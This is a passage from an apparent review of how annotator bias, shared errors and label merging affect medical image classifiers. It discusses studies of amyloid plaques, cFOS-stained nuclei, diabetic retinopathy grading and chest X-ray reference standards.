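One-sided bias can be worse than random error even when the AUC doesn't show it, because AUC measures only the order in which a model ranks images. If annotators call a random quarter of healthy images "pneumonia", an image with a 20% chance of pneumonia gets a positive label 40% of the time, and one with a 60% chance gets it 70% of the time. The order is the same, so with enough images the AUC would not change. But an image with a 40% chance of pneumonia now gets a positive label 55% of the time, which takes it over the usual cut-off of 50%, so more healthy children would be sent for treatment.

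Using several annotators can reduce this harm if only some of them are biased. If five radiologists each label a fifth of the images and only one has this habit, the image with the 40% chance gets a positive label 43% of the time and stays below the cut-off. The study assumed that several readers had divided the images among themselves, but it did not vary the number of readers or have any image labelled twice.

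It tested a remedy that penalises the model during training for giving different predictions for two randomly flipped versions of the same X-ray, which discourages it from memorising individual labels. AUC ranged from 65% to 79% without the penalty and from 75% to 84% with it. The researchers warn that a bias shared by every reader would be close to impossible to correct with this penalty, and recommend testing the model on a small set of images on which the readers have reached a consensus. That would expose the habits of individual readers, but an error that remains after their discussion would also be in the test labels.

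### Annotators who copy one another

Annotators who share errors are equivalent to a smaller number of independent annotators, as calculated in the previous section. Herde and colleagues tested an extreme case. They simulated ten annotators for the CIFAR-10 photographs. One was right only 5% of the time, and the other nine were more accurate on some kinds of image than on others. They then added 90 annotators who shared a single random guess for each image. Each annotator labelled a random fifth of the images, so an average image had two labels from the original ten and 18 identical guesses.

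In a second test, they instead added ten copies of each of three original annotators, including the one who was nearly always wrong. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models on test images.

| Training method | Original ten | With 90 identical guessers | With 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 78.9% | 14.1% | 65.2% |
| Estimates each annotator's accuracy | – | 21.7% | 87.8% |
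| Also gives less weight to similar annotators | 84.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| True labels | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.3% |

The guessers outvoted everyone else, so the majority-vote model did barely better than chance. Estimating each annotator's accuracy hardly helped, because a method that assumes independence treats 18 matching answers on an image as overwhelming evidence. The full method learns a numerical profile of each annotator and gives less weight to those with many near-duplicates. It recovered almost all the lost accuracy on the photographs. In a similar test on printed letters, it gave the 90 guessers together about as much weight as one of the original annotators.

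Reducing the weight of similar annotators made little difference in the second test. Copies of a useful annotator label different images, so they add information, and the method can learn to discount the bad annotator and the copies from their error rates alone. With or without the reduced weights, the method did better than the full method had with ten annotators. Similarity between annotators is therefore not always harmful. In these tests, it did the most damage when the matching answers were worthless.

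Herde and colleagues chose the training settings for every method by checking accuracy on a small set of images with true labels. A developer working on an ambiguous task would not have such a set, so the methods may perform worse in practice than these results suggest.

### When up to half the annotators answer at random

Annotators who guess do much less damage if they guess independently. Wullschleger and colleagues used photographs of easily confused animal species. Twenty members of the public had labelled them, with about five labels per photograph. The researchers replaced every label from up to half of these people with a random one. They then tested how well several methods recovered the true species from the labels alone, without training a classifier.

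Their own methods come from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. In its simplest form, the probability that an annotator labels an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An annotator with ability 1 is right 73% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 27% of the time on an item of difficulty 2. The true labels are unknown, so the procedure estimates them along with the abilities and difficulties, in a loop like Dawid and Skene's.

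With the original labels, the best item-response model had an F1 score of 0.846, against 0.843 for Dawid and Skene's algorithm and 0.812 for majority vote. All the methods handled a few random annotators. The advantage of the more complex methods over majority vote grew with the number of random annotators. Dawid and Skene's algorithm generally did better than the item-response models when there were few random annotators and worse when there were many.

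With 15 species, two independent guessers choose the same one only once in 15 times, so their votes rarely add up to a false majority. In the experiment by Herde and colleagues, the guessers always agreed. They also made up 90% of the annotators, compared with at most half in the other experiment, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of agreement.

Wullschleger and colleagues also introduced errors shared by all annotators. They picked 10% of the training items in two other datasets, one of music clips and one of sentence pairs, and shifted every annotator's label on each of these items by the same amount. Annotators who had originally been correct now agreed on the same wrong label, so no one could detect these errors from the labels alone.

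Only one method, which trains on easy items first and adds harder ones as the classifier improves, both memorised fewer of the false labels than a majority-vote model and made better predictions on the test set. The improvement in predictions was not statistically significant. The test was also mild, because the planted errors fell on random clips. A classifier might still recognise a jazz clip labelled "metal" by its similarity to the other jazz clips. If the errors had fallen on one recognisable kind of clip, the classifier could have learned to mislabel that kind.

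### Do real annotators err in these ways?

These experiments show what happens if annotators make a particular kind of error, but they can't show whether real annotators make it. The choice of error can determine which method performs best. In one test, Wullschleger and colleagues generated labels from an item-response model, with about 45% of them wrong. Classifiers that used the same kind of model beat the best competing method once each item had enough labels. On six datasets with labels from real annotators, a different method had the best F1 overall.

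The benefit is also much smaller with real annotators than in simulation. With the 90 identical simulated guessers, the full method by Herde and colleagues beat majority vote by 68 percentage points. On two sets of labels from real online workers, the gains were smaller but still useful. Accuracy rose from 64.6% to 74.3% for music genres and from 81.0% to 86.7% for photographs of places.

Most of the simulations also choose which items to mislabel without regard to how hard they are. *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* lists this among its limitations and gives the example of a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 to some readers. Herde and colleagues simulate experts more realistically by making some annotators good at five groups of similar images and bad at five others. But they draw each annotator's weak groups at random, so another annotator can often label those images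 correctly. Doctors may all struggle with the same cases, as radiologists do with early cancers. The breast pathologists split almost evenly on one slide and agreed fully on others, which would also be very unlikely if errors were spread randomly across the slides.

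## Experiments that train on one expert and on several for the same images

Simulations can't show how real experts err, so some researchers ask several experts to label the same images. They train a separate model on each expert's labels and another on the merged labels, then compare the results. All the models train on the same images, so any difference in the results comes from the labels or from chance in training. But nobody knows the correct labels, so the researchers have to choose whose labels to test the models on. Two studies of brain tissue used this design, and in both, that choice affects how much merging seems to help.

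### Five experts and 20,099 images

In *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, Wong, Tang and colleagues (2022) studied deposits of amyloid beta, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. These deposits include diffuse plaques, which are sparse and scattered, cored plaques, which have a dense centre, and vessel deposits, which form rings around blood vessels. The team had previously trained a model on one expert's labels and was concerned that it had learned the expert's bias.

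Software picked out possible deposits on brain slides from 29 patients at three American medical centres, and the researchers selected 20,099 images at random. Five neuropathologists and two undergraduates with no training in the field each independently labelled every image with whichever of the three kinds of deposit they saw. The table shows how much the five experts agreed.

| Deposit | Marked by all five, among images any expert marked | Cohen's kappa, average over pairs |
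|---|---|---|
| Diffuse plaque | 65% | 0.46 |
| Vessel deposit | 33% | 0.76 |
| Cored plaque | 11% | 0.50 |

Diffuse plaques have the most unanimous images but the lowest kappa. They appear in about 88% of the test images, so two experts would agree on roughly 79% of images by chance. Experts disagreed most about cored plaques. Of the images that any expert marked as cored, 44% were marked by only one.

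Few of these differences were careless mistakes. Six months later the experts relabelled some of the images, including many they had marked as cored or as vessel deposits, and each gave the same answer as before more than 90% of the time. An expert who twice marks a plaque that four colleagues ignore probably has a different idea of what a cored plaque looks like.

The researchers merged the experts' labels using five rules, from consensus-of-one to consensus-of-five. They left the undergraduates out of the consensus, but in a separate comparison, a model trained on one undergraduate's labels responded to wider areas of each image than the consensus-of-two model did. The two models' annotators differed in both expertise and number, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

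For each set of labels, the team trained four networks, each on a different three-quarters of the training images. A consensus network learned from five times as many judgements as a single-expert network. The team's earlier work suggested that accuracy levels off at around 20,000 training images, but each network here was trained on only about 10,000, so having a single expert label more images might have closed part of the gap.

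### What the headline figures compare

Wong and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by average precision. This measure starts from a ranking of all test images, from the most to the least likely to contain a cored plaque. At any cut-off in the ranking, precision is the share of images above it that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives that lie above it. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the share of test images that are positive.

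| Deposit | Random ranking | Single-expert models | Consensus models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cored plaque | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Vessel deposit | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Diffuse plaque | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The consensus column averages the models for all five rules. Its scores are 0.06 higher for both of the rarer deposits, but this difference may not come from merging, because the two columns come from different tests. The researchers scored each single-expert model on its own expert's labels and each consensus model on labels made with its own consensus rule. If consensus labels are easier to predict, a consensus model will score higher even if it has learned nothing more about plaques.

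The paper contains evidence that consensus-of-two labels are easier for models to predict. On the first set of test images, models scored higher on these labels than on individual experts' labels for all three deposits, regardless of how the team had trained the models. Merging removes some of the odd decisions that no model could predict, so part of the advantage may come from the test labels.

### Why consensus labels favour a consensus model

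Scoring both kinds of model on the same consensus labels would make the tests identical but create a different problem. Suppose one model learns from a single radiologist from the theory section and another from the average of five, including that one. The radiologists have a typical personal bias of 10 points and a shared error of 5, and their slips have averaged out. The table gives each model's typical error against different test labels.

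| Test labels | Single-expert model | Consensus model |
|---|---|---|
| True scores | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| Average of the same five radiologists | 8.9 | 0 |
| Average of five new radiologists | 11.0 | 6.3 |

The consensus model looks perfect when tested against the same five radiologists, because their labels contain exactly the errors it has learned. Testing against new radiologists is much more realistic, but it can't reveal the error that all the radiologists share. If that shared error were 30 points instead of 5, merging would barely help, because the true error would be 31.6 for the single-expert model and 30.3 for the consensus model. The other two rows would not change, because they measure error against radiologists' labels.

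In *How Many Annotators Do We Need?*, Wilm, Bertram and colleagues (2020) trained models to find dividing cells in tumours from dogs, using labels from twelve veterinary pathologists. The median F1 score was 0.726 for models trained on one pathologist, 0.75 for a consensus of three and 0.763 for a consensus of eleven. The correct answers in the test were the cells that at least seven of the same twelve pathologists had marked. Eleven of those twelve had therefore also labelled the training data for each eleven-pathologist model, which gave these models an advantage. Even so, their median score only equalled that of the best model trained on a single pathologist. The researchers call their pathologist-defined ground truth the study's major limitation.

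### Scoring every model on every expert

No set of test labels was obviously the right one, so Wong and colleagues compared the models in four ways.

| Scheme | Labels used to score each model |
|---|---|
| Self | Only the kind it was trained on |
| Consensus benchmarks | All five sets of consensus labels |
| Individual benchmarks | All five experts' labels |
| All benchmarks | All ten sets |

The consensus models had the higher average in every scheme. The researchers found this surprising for the individual benchmarks, because they had trained each single-expert model to imitate one of the experts who supplied the test labels. However, they tested each of these models against all five experts' labels, so 80 of the 100 scores for single-expert models measure how well a model trained on one expert predicts a different expert.

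A consensus model should do better in that comparison. In the radiologists' example, the average of all five has a typical distance of 8.9 points from any one member of the panel, compared with 12.6 points for a model trained on one radiologist and scored on all five in turn. The consensus model is also trained on every expert used to score it, whereas a single-expert model is trained on only one of the five. The comparison therefore shows which model best suits this panel. That is useful to a hospital where those five experts work, but it doesn't show how well either model would suit a sixth.

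The p-values are also hard to interpret. The researchers gave none for the self scheme because 20 scores of each kind were too few, but they gave them for the individual benchmarks, which have 100. Those 100 scores come from the same 20 networks, each scored five times on the same nine test slides. Any two networks trained on the same set of labels also share two-thirds of their training images. If the scores had an average correlation of only 0.2, 100 of them would count as about 5 independent scores under the formula for the effective number of annotators. The tests therefore don't show how likely the result is to hold with five other experts.

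Consensus-of-two had the highest average score among the consensus rules, so the team chose it for the next stage. Picking the best of five rules by their scores on the test images inflates the chosen rule's score, so it needed a test on new images.

### Fourteen new patients

In the second phase, the same seven people labelled 10,511 images each. This time the researchers scored each single-expert model only on new labels from the expert it was trained on, which made the comparison fair to those models. They scored the consensus-of-two model against each of the five experts and averaged the results.

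The consensus model still did better in most comparisons. Its largest lead was 0.22 in average precision for vessel deposits, though with a standard deviation of 0.18. The single-expert models were slightly ahead only in average precision for cored plaques.

A likely explanation is that a consensus model can't reproduce an expert's personal habits but learns from labels with fewer accidental errors. Vessel deposits are rare, so each network had only about 200 positive examples, and a few wrong labels could substantially harm training. The experts also agreed well on these deposits, so there were few personal habits to reproduce. With cored plaques, the experts' habits differed so much that a model trained on one expert could predict that expert's labels better than a consensus model could.

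Two features of the design make the size of the advantage uncertain. First, only 6,476 of the images came from the 14 new patients. The other 4,035 were repeats from the first phase, and the models had trained on many of the originals. Repeats probably help each model on the kind of labels it learned from, which would make the consensus model's lead on individual experts' labels more impressive and its lead on consensus labels less so. Second, the team selected 3,000 of the new images with the individual experts' models and 3,476 with the consensus model, and it is hard to predict which side this favoured.

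A follow-up study, *Learning fast and fine-grained detection of amyloid neuropathologies from coarse-grained expert labels* (Wong, Magaki and colleagues, 2023), reused the first phase's labels to train a faster model and tested it on new cases that four experts had annotated. The model agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with one another on cored plaques, and better on vessel deposits. But the team did not train a version on one expert's labels, so the study can't show whether merging labels contributed to the result.

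### Merging outlines with STAPLE

In *On the objectivity, reliability, and validity of deep learning enabled bioimage analyses*, Segebarth, Griebel and colleagues (2020) asked whether the choice of annotator can change a scientific finding. Their images showed mouse brain tissue stained for cFOS, a protein whose level rises in active nerve cells. Five neuroscientists outlined every cell nucleus containing cFOS in 36 training images and nine test images, with about 35 nuclei per image. Many nuclei glow only faintly, and there is no objective rule for separating the signal from the background.

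Outlines are harder to merge than yes-or-no labels. The team merged them with STAPLE, which Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004) introduced in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)*. STAPLE treats each pixel as a separate item that either belongs to a nucleus or doesn't. Like Dawid and Skene's algorithm, it alternates between estimating the pixels' probabilities and estimating each expert's sensitivity and specificity until the estimates converge.

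Suppose nuclei cover 10% of an image. Experts A and B each mark 90% of the nucleus pixels and wrongly mark 5% of the background. Expert C is more cautious and marks 50% of the nucleus pixels and 0.1% of the background. A pixel that only A marks has a 10% chance of belonging to a nucleus, while one that only C marks has a 38% chance. If A and B mark a pixel and C doesn't, the chance is 95%, because C misses half of the nucleus pixels.

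The team used the version of STAPLE in the software toolkit ITK, which outputs a map of probabilities between 0 and 1, according to ITK's documentation. A cut-off turns the map into a single set of outlines. STAPLE can't detect an error that all the experts share, for the same reason that Dawid and Skene's method can't. Because it works pixel by pixel, it can also produce shapes that nobody drew. Griebel, Segebarth and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-enabled segmentation of ambiguous bioimages with deepflash2*, warn that merging annotations can join two cells into one, and they corrected such cases in their test images.

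### One annotator's habits can change a finding

Segebarth and colleagues trained three kinds of model. Single-expert models learned from one person's outlines, consensus models learned from the merged outlines, and ensembles averaged the outputs of four consensus models. The team counted a nucleus as found if the model's outline and the reference outline overlapped by at least half of their combined area, and calculated F1 from the matches.

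The single-expert models did worst against the merged outlines. Consensus models did about as well as the human experts, and ensembles did best, with an F1 of 0.77. The same five people supplied the training and test outlines, a weakness this test shares with the one with the twelve pathologists.

For a more practical measure, the researchers also used the models to analyse 283 images from 20 mice. Seven mice had stayed in their home cage, seven had returned to a familiar box, and six had returned to a box where they had received electric shocks. The researchers compared each pair of groups on the number of cFOS nuclei and their average brightness in five parts of the hippocampus, making 30 comparisons.

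In CA1, a part of the hippocampus, every model found more cFOS nuclei in the mice that had returned to a box. All 36 consensus models and all nine ensembles also found a significant increase in brightness, but none of the four models trained on expert 1 did. The paper doesn't explain how expert 1's outlines led to this. Expert 1 may have used a stricter threshold, since skipping faint nuclei raises the average brightness in every group and can hide a difference between them.

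All four networks trained on expert 1's outlines missed the effect, so chance in training is an unlikely cause. Two networks trained on other experts' outlines also missed it in one of the comparisons. Those two failures were probably due to chance, because other networks trained on the same experts' outlines detected the effect.

The researchers then took a majority vote among the models of each kind on whether each of the 30 effects was significant. The results were the same for all three kinds. So a laboratory could have trained a separate model on each expert and taken a majority vote on each effect, without ever merging the experts' outlines. It would still have needed several experts, because no single-expert model agreed with the majority on all 30 effects.

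Mice that had received shocks froze when they returned to the box, which confirms, independently of the annotations, that the groups differed. But this behaviour can't show how bright the nuclei in CA1 should have been, so the majority's answer on brightness could still be wrong.

### Merging annotators or averaging models

The ensembles, which learn from merged outlines and average several networks, gave the most consistent results. Networks trained on identical data still differ because training involves random choices, such as their starting values. Averaging reduces those differences no matter who drew the outlines. The table shows which combinations the team tried and how well models of each kind agreed with one another.

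| Training outlines | One network | Average of four networks |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's | Moderate agreement | Not reported |
| Merged | Moderate agreement | Substantial to almost perfect agreement |

By this measure, merging made little difference, and the large improvement came with averaging. Part of that improvement may have come from extra data, because the four networks in an ensemble were together trained on all 36 training images, while each network alone was trained on 27. Agreement among models also doesn't show that they are accurate, since four networks that had all learned expert 1's habits could agree almost perfectly.

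One of the paper's reviewers asked for the missing combination, an ensemble trained on a single expert. In their published reply, Segebarth and colleagues instead described training models on all the experts' outlines without merging them, which they had found unstable. They had also tried Guan and colleagues' model, which has one output per annotator, but dropped it because it added complexity without improving the results. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the ensembles' advantage a laboratory with one expert could have gained with some extra computing.

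All four networks trained on expert 1 missed the increase in brightness, so their average would probably have missed it too. Averaging might have corrected the two isolated failures among the networks trained on the other experts. This suggests that averaging networks reduces the effect of randomness in training, but that removing one expert's bias requires labels from other people.

The reviewer also suggested dividing the images among the experts instead of having everyone outline all of them. Griebel and colleagues later compared the two arrangements for the same total number of annotations. Dividing the images worked better when there were few annotations, because the model was trained on more varied images, but having every expert outline each image worked better when there were more. They evaluated the models against merged outlines, which may favour models trained on merged outlines.

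Wong and colleagues built ensembles differently, by freezing their five single-expert networks and training a small final layer to weight each one for each kind of deposit. These ensembles generally beat single networks, mainly on cored plaques and vessel deposits. But the study has no ensemble of five networks trained on the same expert, so it can't separate the effect of combining networks from the effect of using several experts either.

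They also added a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. Average precision changed by less than 0.01 on average, and adding five such networks did no more harm, even though they made up half of the ensemble. The researchers conclude that recruiting many varied annotators carries little risk, but this holds only when the developer has trustworthy labels for setting the weights. Here, the final layer was trained on the labels it was supposed to reproduce, which made it easy to detect the networks whose outputs were no better than guesses.

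The researchers acknowledge that a consensus rule has no such protection. If five labellers each marked a random 6% of images as cored, about the experts' own rate, about 3% of images would get marks from at least two of them. A consensus-of-two rule would then produce about half as many positive labels as a typical expert gives, by chance alone.

### Four other laboratories

Segebarth's team tested its ensembles on images from four other laboratories, three studying cFOS in mice and one studying nerve cells in zebrafish. Each laboratory supplied only five training images. One expert at each laboratory had also counted the cells by hand, and the team compared those counts with the ensembles'. The table shows cell density relative to the comparison group, for ensembles trained from scratch.

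| Comparison | Counted by hand | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Münster mice, late against early memory test | 1.65 | 1.70 |
| Innsbruck mice, after unlearning a fear against home cage | 3.92 | 2.26 |
| Innsbruck mice, responded to a drug treatment against untreated | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Innsbruck mice, did not respond against untreated | 1.05 | 1.63 |
| Würzburg zebrafish, one gene suppressed against normal | 0.28 | 0.45 |

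The human and ensemble results always agreed on whether a difference was statistically significant, including in a sixth comparison, between the mice that responded to the drugs and those that didn't. They agreed less on its size. In one Innsbruck experiment, the expert found almost four times as many cells after the mice had unlearned a fear, while the ensemble found little more than twice as many. Among the mice that did not respond, the increase was 5% by the expert's count and 63% by the ensemble's. Neither increase was significant, but that group contained only three animals.

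Reaching the right conclusion was also a weak test of the models. When the team applied its original mouse models to the zebrafish images without retraining them, the outlines were very poor, but the results still showed that suppressing the gene reduced the number of cells, because an effect this large can be detected even with poor outlines.

These tests are less independent than they might seem from the number of laboratories, because experts 1, 3, 4 and 5 from the original team drew the training outlines for the three mouse laboratories. Only the zebrafish training images had new annotators. The hand counts are a better outside check because each laboratory's own expert made them. But the team trained no single-expert models on these images, so the results can't show whether such a model would have matched the hand counts just as well.

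The researchers also discarded any consensus model that did worse than the worst human expert on even one validation image, judged against the merged outlines. In the Innsbruck experiment on unlearned fear, only two of every five models trained from scratch passed this test, whereas for the zebrafish they all did. Segebarth and colleagues published these numbers after the reviewer pointed out that discarding weak models would make ensembles look better. In the original laboratory every consensus model passed, so discarding can't explain the results there.

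### Several annotators as a check on the model

Segebarth and colleagues argue that a project needs several annotators because they reduce the influence of one person's bias on the training labels and are essential for judging how good the model is. Expert 1's case supports the second reason better than any overall score does. Models trained on expert 1 matched that expert's own outlines with an F1 of 0.73, close to the 0.77 that the ensembles reached against the merged outlines. A laboratory with no other annotator would have had little reason to worry, because the problem became visible only when the team compared expert 1 with the other four.

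This kind of check requires only a set of images that everyone has labelled, without merging the labels. A single score against merged outlines doesn't show which expert differs from the rest. A later mouse study that used the same software, *Vestibular nucleus stimulation for ameliorating locomotor dynamics in a Parkinsonian mouse model*, scored its ensemble and its three annotators against outlines estimated from those same annotators. The ensemble mostly did at least as well as the individuals, but a labelling habit common to all three would have raised every score.

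Expert 1 had the lowest agreement with the other experts on three of the four sets of mouse images, so the difference was persistent, but it wasn't necessarily a mistake. Expert 1 may have been too strict and rejected real nuclei that the other four outlined, or the other four may have counted background glow as signal.

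## Tests against diagnoses settled by discussion among specialists

Independent labels showed that expert 1 differed from the other neuroscientists, but not who was right. Researchers can also use adjudication, where the experts discuss their disagreements until they settle on one label. Medical researchers often do this for the test set.

Testing a model against diagnoses that specialists settled by discussion gives stronger evidence than testing it against a vote among the training annotators, provided the specialists labelled none of the training data. The model then can't score well by copying the specialists' personal biases. Discussion can also correct a mistake that most of the specialists made, which a vote would have kept as the reference diagnosis.

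Much of the evidence comes from studies of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. Doctors grade photographs of the retina as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, the most advanced stage. Patients graded moderate or worse need to see a specialist.

### One output for each doctor

Guan and colleagues, who ran the corrupted-digit experiment, developed their model, which has one output per annotator, for this disease. They trained it on 126,522 photographs graded by 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees, most of whom had seen only a small fraction of the images. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55.4% of the time. A doctor who graded an image twice gave it the same grade only 70.7% of the time, so much of the disagreement came from individual doctors' inconsistency rather than fixed differences between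 doctors.

Three retina specialists graded the 3,547 test images and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The training data excluded all grades by doctors who had graded test images. This kept the test independent, but it meant training without the most expert annotators.

Their baseline network learned to predict the average opinion on each image, a soft label. In the alternative, a single shared network processed the image and fed 31 small output layers. Thirty of these each learned to predict the grades of one ophthalmologist who had graded at least 1,000 images, and the last learned to predict those of all the remaining doctors, treated as one doctor. If a doctor had not graded an image, that doctor's output did not count towards the training loss. For a new image, the researchers averaged the 31 predictions.

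Separate outputs might help when, for example, a strict doctor grades one photograph "moderate" and a lenient doctor grades a nearly identical one "mild". A network with a single output gets contradictory targets and cannot attribute the difference to the doctors. A network with separate outputs can fit the difference in the two doctors' output layers, while its shared layers learn what both doctors saw. The final prediction also draws on 31 modelled opinions, even though only a few doctors graded any one training image.

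In a second stage, the researchers froze the network and learned how much weight each doctor's output should get. For each training image, they combined only the outputs for doctors who had not graded it, and adjusted the weights to bring the combined prediction closer to the average grade from the doctors who had graded it. A doctor's output therefore couldn't gain weight by reproducing that doctor's own label.

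This procedure favours a doctor whose errors differ from everyone else's. Suppose three outputs, A, B and C, are equally accurate, but the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.8, while C's errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with either. Weighting each doctor by individual accuracy would give all three equal weights. But A and B tend to make the same mistakes and C does more to cancel them, so the weights that minimise the squared error of the combined prediction are 4/15 each for A and B and 7/15 for C.

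| Training method | Wrong grade on the five-step scale | Wrong on whether disease is moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Average opinion | 23.83% | 9.92% |
| One output per doctor, equal weights | 21.86% | 9.75% |
| One output per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% | 9.07% |

The full method misgraded about 730 of the 3,547 images, compared with about 845 for the baseline. All three models learned from the same grades, so extra labels can't explain the improvement. The test labels came from other people and didn't favour any of the models. The comparison is therefore cleaner than those in the studies of brain tissue.

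The researchers also tried re-estimating the training labels with an algorithm that, like Dawid and Skene's, gives more weight to doctors who seem reliable. This lowered the five-grade error by only 0.09 percentage points. Knowing who gave each grade was apparently more useful for training the network than for correcting the labels beforehand. But the experiment did not include a 31-output network trained with the doctors' names randomly shuffled, so some of the gain may come from averaging many outputs.

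Training the baseline on all five grades instead of a yes-or-no label cut its error in identifying moderate or worse disease from 11.27% to 9.92%. This simpler change reduced the error more than modelling the doctors did. The study didn't test a model trained on a single expert, and even the baseline learned from dozens of doctors. The results therefore show how to make better use of several annotators, but not how much a developer loses by hiring only one.

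Weights that varied with the image did slightly worse than fixed ones, although Guan and colleagues had expected some doctors to be more reliable on certain kinds of image, such as those from a particular camera. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, found this result surprising, because their models could predict from a photograph alone whether doctors would disagree about it. The two findings are compatible, since a blurred photograph can be harder for every doctor without changing whose opinion deserves the most weight.

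### What discussion finds that a vote misses

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much discussion adds to a vote. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs and then discussed every photograph on which they differed. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussion. The specialists' final consensus was that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease.

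| Who graded | Share of the 210 cases found |
|---|---|
| Each retina specialist alone | 74.4% to 82.1% |
| Vote of the three retina specialists | 88.1% |
| Each ophthalmologist alone | 74.9% to 76.4% |
| Vote of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% |

The specialists' vote missed 25 cases (11.9%) that they identified only in discussion. In 22 of these, the result of the vote was no retinopathy. During discussion, the specialists also downgraded ten images that the vote had graded as moderate or worse. The figures probably overstate the specialists' accuracy relative to the ophthalmologists', since the specialists' own consensus was the standard.

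A retina specialist then looked for the cause of each of the 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' vote and the consensus. In 36%, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like disease, and 16% were disagreements about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed.

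Overlooking a tiny bulge is close to a slip, which more votes can correct. The three ophthalmologists' vote found 83.8% of cases, only slightly less than the 84.9% it would have found if they had missed cases independently. A larger panel might therefore have found many of the missed cases without any discussion, although three graders are too few to show whether there are some cases that almost every grader would miss.

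Dust on a camera lens leaves a mark on many photographs and can mislead several doctors in the same way each time. Krause and colleagues call discussion critical for correcting the resulting errors.

The specialists also began with different ideas of where one grade ended and the next began. They resolved many disagreements by agreeing on sharper definitions, and said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors are in everyday practice. Some of the "missed" cases may therefore reflect the ordinary definitions a doctor uses when working alone.

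### A small adjudicated set for a very large training set

Discussion takes a lot of specialists' time. Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, describe a panel of three retina specialists who independently agreed on 329 of 499 cases. The other 170 went through up to 15 further reviews each, which could add as many as 2,550 reviews to the original 1,497.

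Krause and colleagues had 1,665,151 training images, so even one independent grade from each of three specialists would have required almost five million grades. They instead used cheaper labels from ophthalmologists and the grading centres of EyePACS, a screening service. The model had a separate output for each source, much as Guan and colleagues' model had one for each doctor. The specialists adjudicated only 3,737 other images, which the team used for tuning.

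Tuning means choosing the settings that training does not adjust, such as image resolution, network design and when to stop training. A team trains several versions and keeps the one that scores best against the adjudicated labels in the tuning set. Those labels are never used to calculate the training penalty.

The measured benefit of higher image resolution can depend on the choice of standard. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less at the 299 × 299 pixels of an earlier model, but it fills about seven at 779 × 779. On the 1,813 test photographs, higher resolution raised the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when the standard was the specialists' consensus, but by less than one percentage point when it was their vote.

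The likely reason is that the vote had recorded 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy. A model that correctly detected the tiny bulges in those eyes would be scored as wrong. A team that relied on the vote might have concluded that sharper images were not worth the extra computing.

The final model found 97.1% of moderate or worse cases, with false alarms on 7.7% of the other images. Its AUC was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for the earlier model. Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with a substantial improvement, but they also added training data, changed the network's design, sharpened the images and averaged ten networks. They did not tune a second model on voted labels for comparison, so the adjudicated set's contribution is unknown. They left the effect of training on adjudicated labels to future work.

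Developers could also use specialists' time more selectively by having a model choose which images to send to a panel. Raghu and colleagues trained models on individual doctors' grades to predict disagreement, then tested them on a small adjudicated set. Models that predicted disagreement directly did better than models that first predicted the grades at finding images where a single doctor's grade differed from the consensus.

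The discussions can also help train annotators. Schaekermann and colleagues gave ten less specialised eye-care professionals feedback on their mistakes, and showed some of them the specialists' discussions too. Reading the discussions improved average accuracy on one of four conditions in a later test.

### Would another panel reach the same answer?

If discussion brings specialists closer to the truth, two panels should agree with each other more after each has discussed the same images. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,100 chest X-rays in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*. Two panels of three radiologists read each image, and each panel then discussed its disagreements in writing. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can also be used when the annotators vary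 from image to image.

| Finding | Two individual radiologists | Two panels, by vote | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Voting improved agreement on every finding, but discussion clearly improved it further on only two. Radiologists can easily overlook a fracture, and can easily confirm it once a colleague points it out. The panels agreed just as well on fractures without discussion, at 0.75, when the researchers counted a fracture if any of the three radiologists reported one. For findings that are easy to miss but easy to confirm, a different voting rule can replace an expensive discussion.

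For the other findings, the difficulty is often where to set the threshold for reporting them. After discussion, the second panel reported more cases of every finding except fractures than the first panel did. On one X-ray, members of each panel disagreed about a collapsed lung, and the two panels settled on opposite answers. A panel can therefore develop its own threshold, much as an individual can have a personal bias. A test set from one panel doesn't reveal this, because everyone on the panel has agreed to the same answer.

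Two carefully prepared standards can differ even more when they come from different kinds of evidence. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compared annotators' labels for X-ray images, after conflicts were resolved, with labels taken from radiologists' written reports. Of 794 positive image labels, 469 were negative in the reports, and of 618 positive report labels, 245 were negative in the image labels. The same model could score well or poorly depending on which set a developer chose for testing.

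### What discussion costs in independence

Discussion replaces a panel's three separate opinions with one, so researchers can't use the final labels to calculate agreement or apply the formula that estimates three annotators' accuracy. Duggan and colleagues kept the radiologists anonymous to one another to limit the influence of a dominant colleague, but a persuasive, mistaken argument can still sway an anonymous panel.

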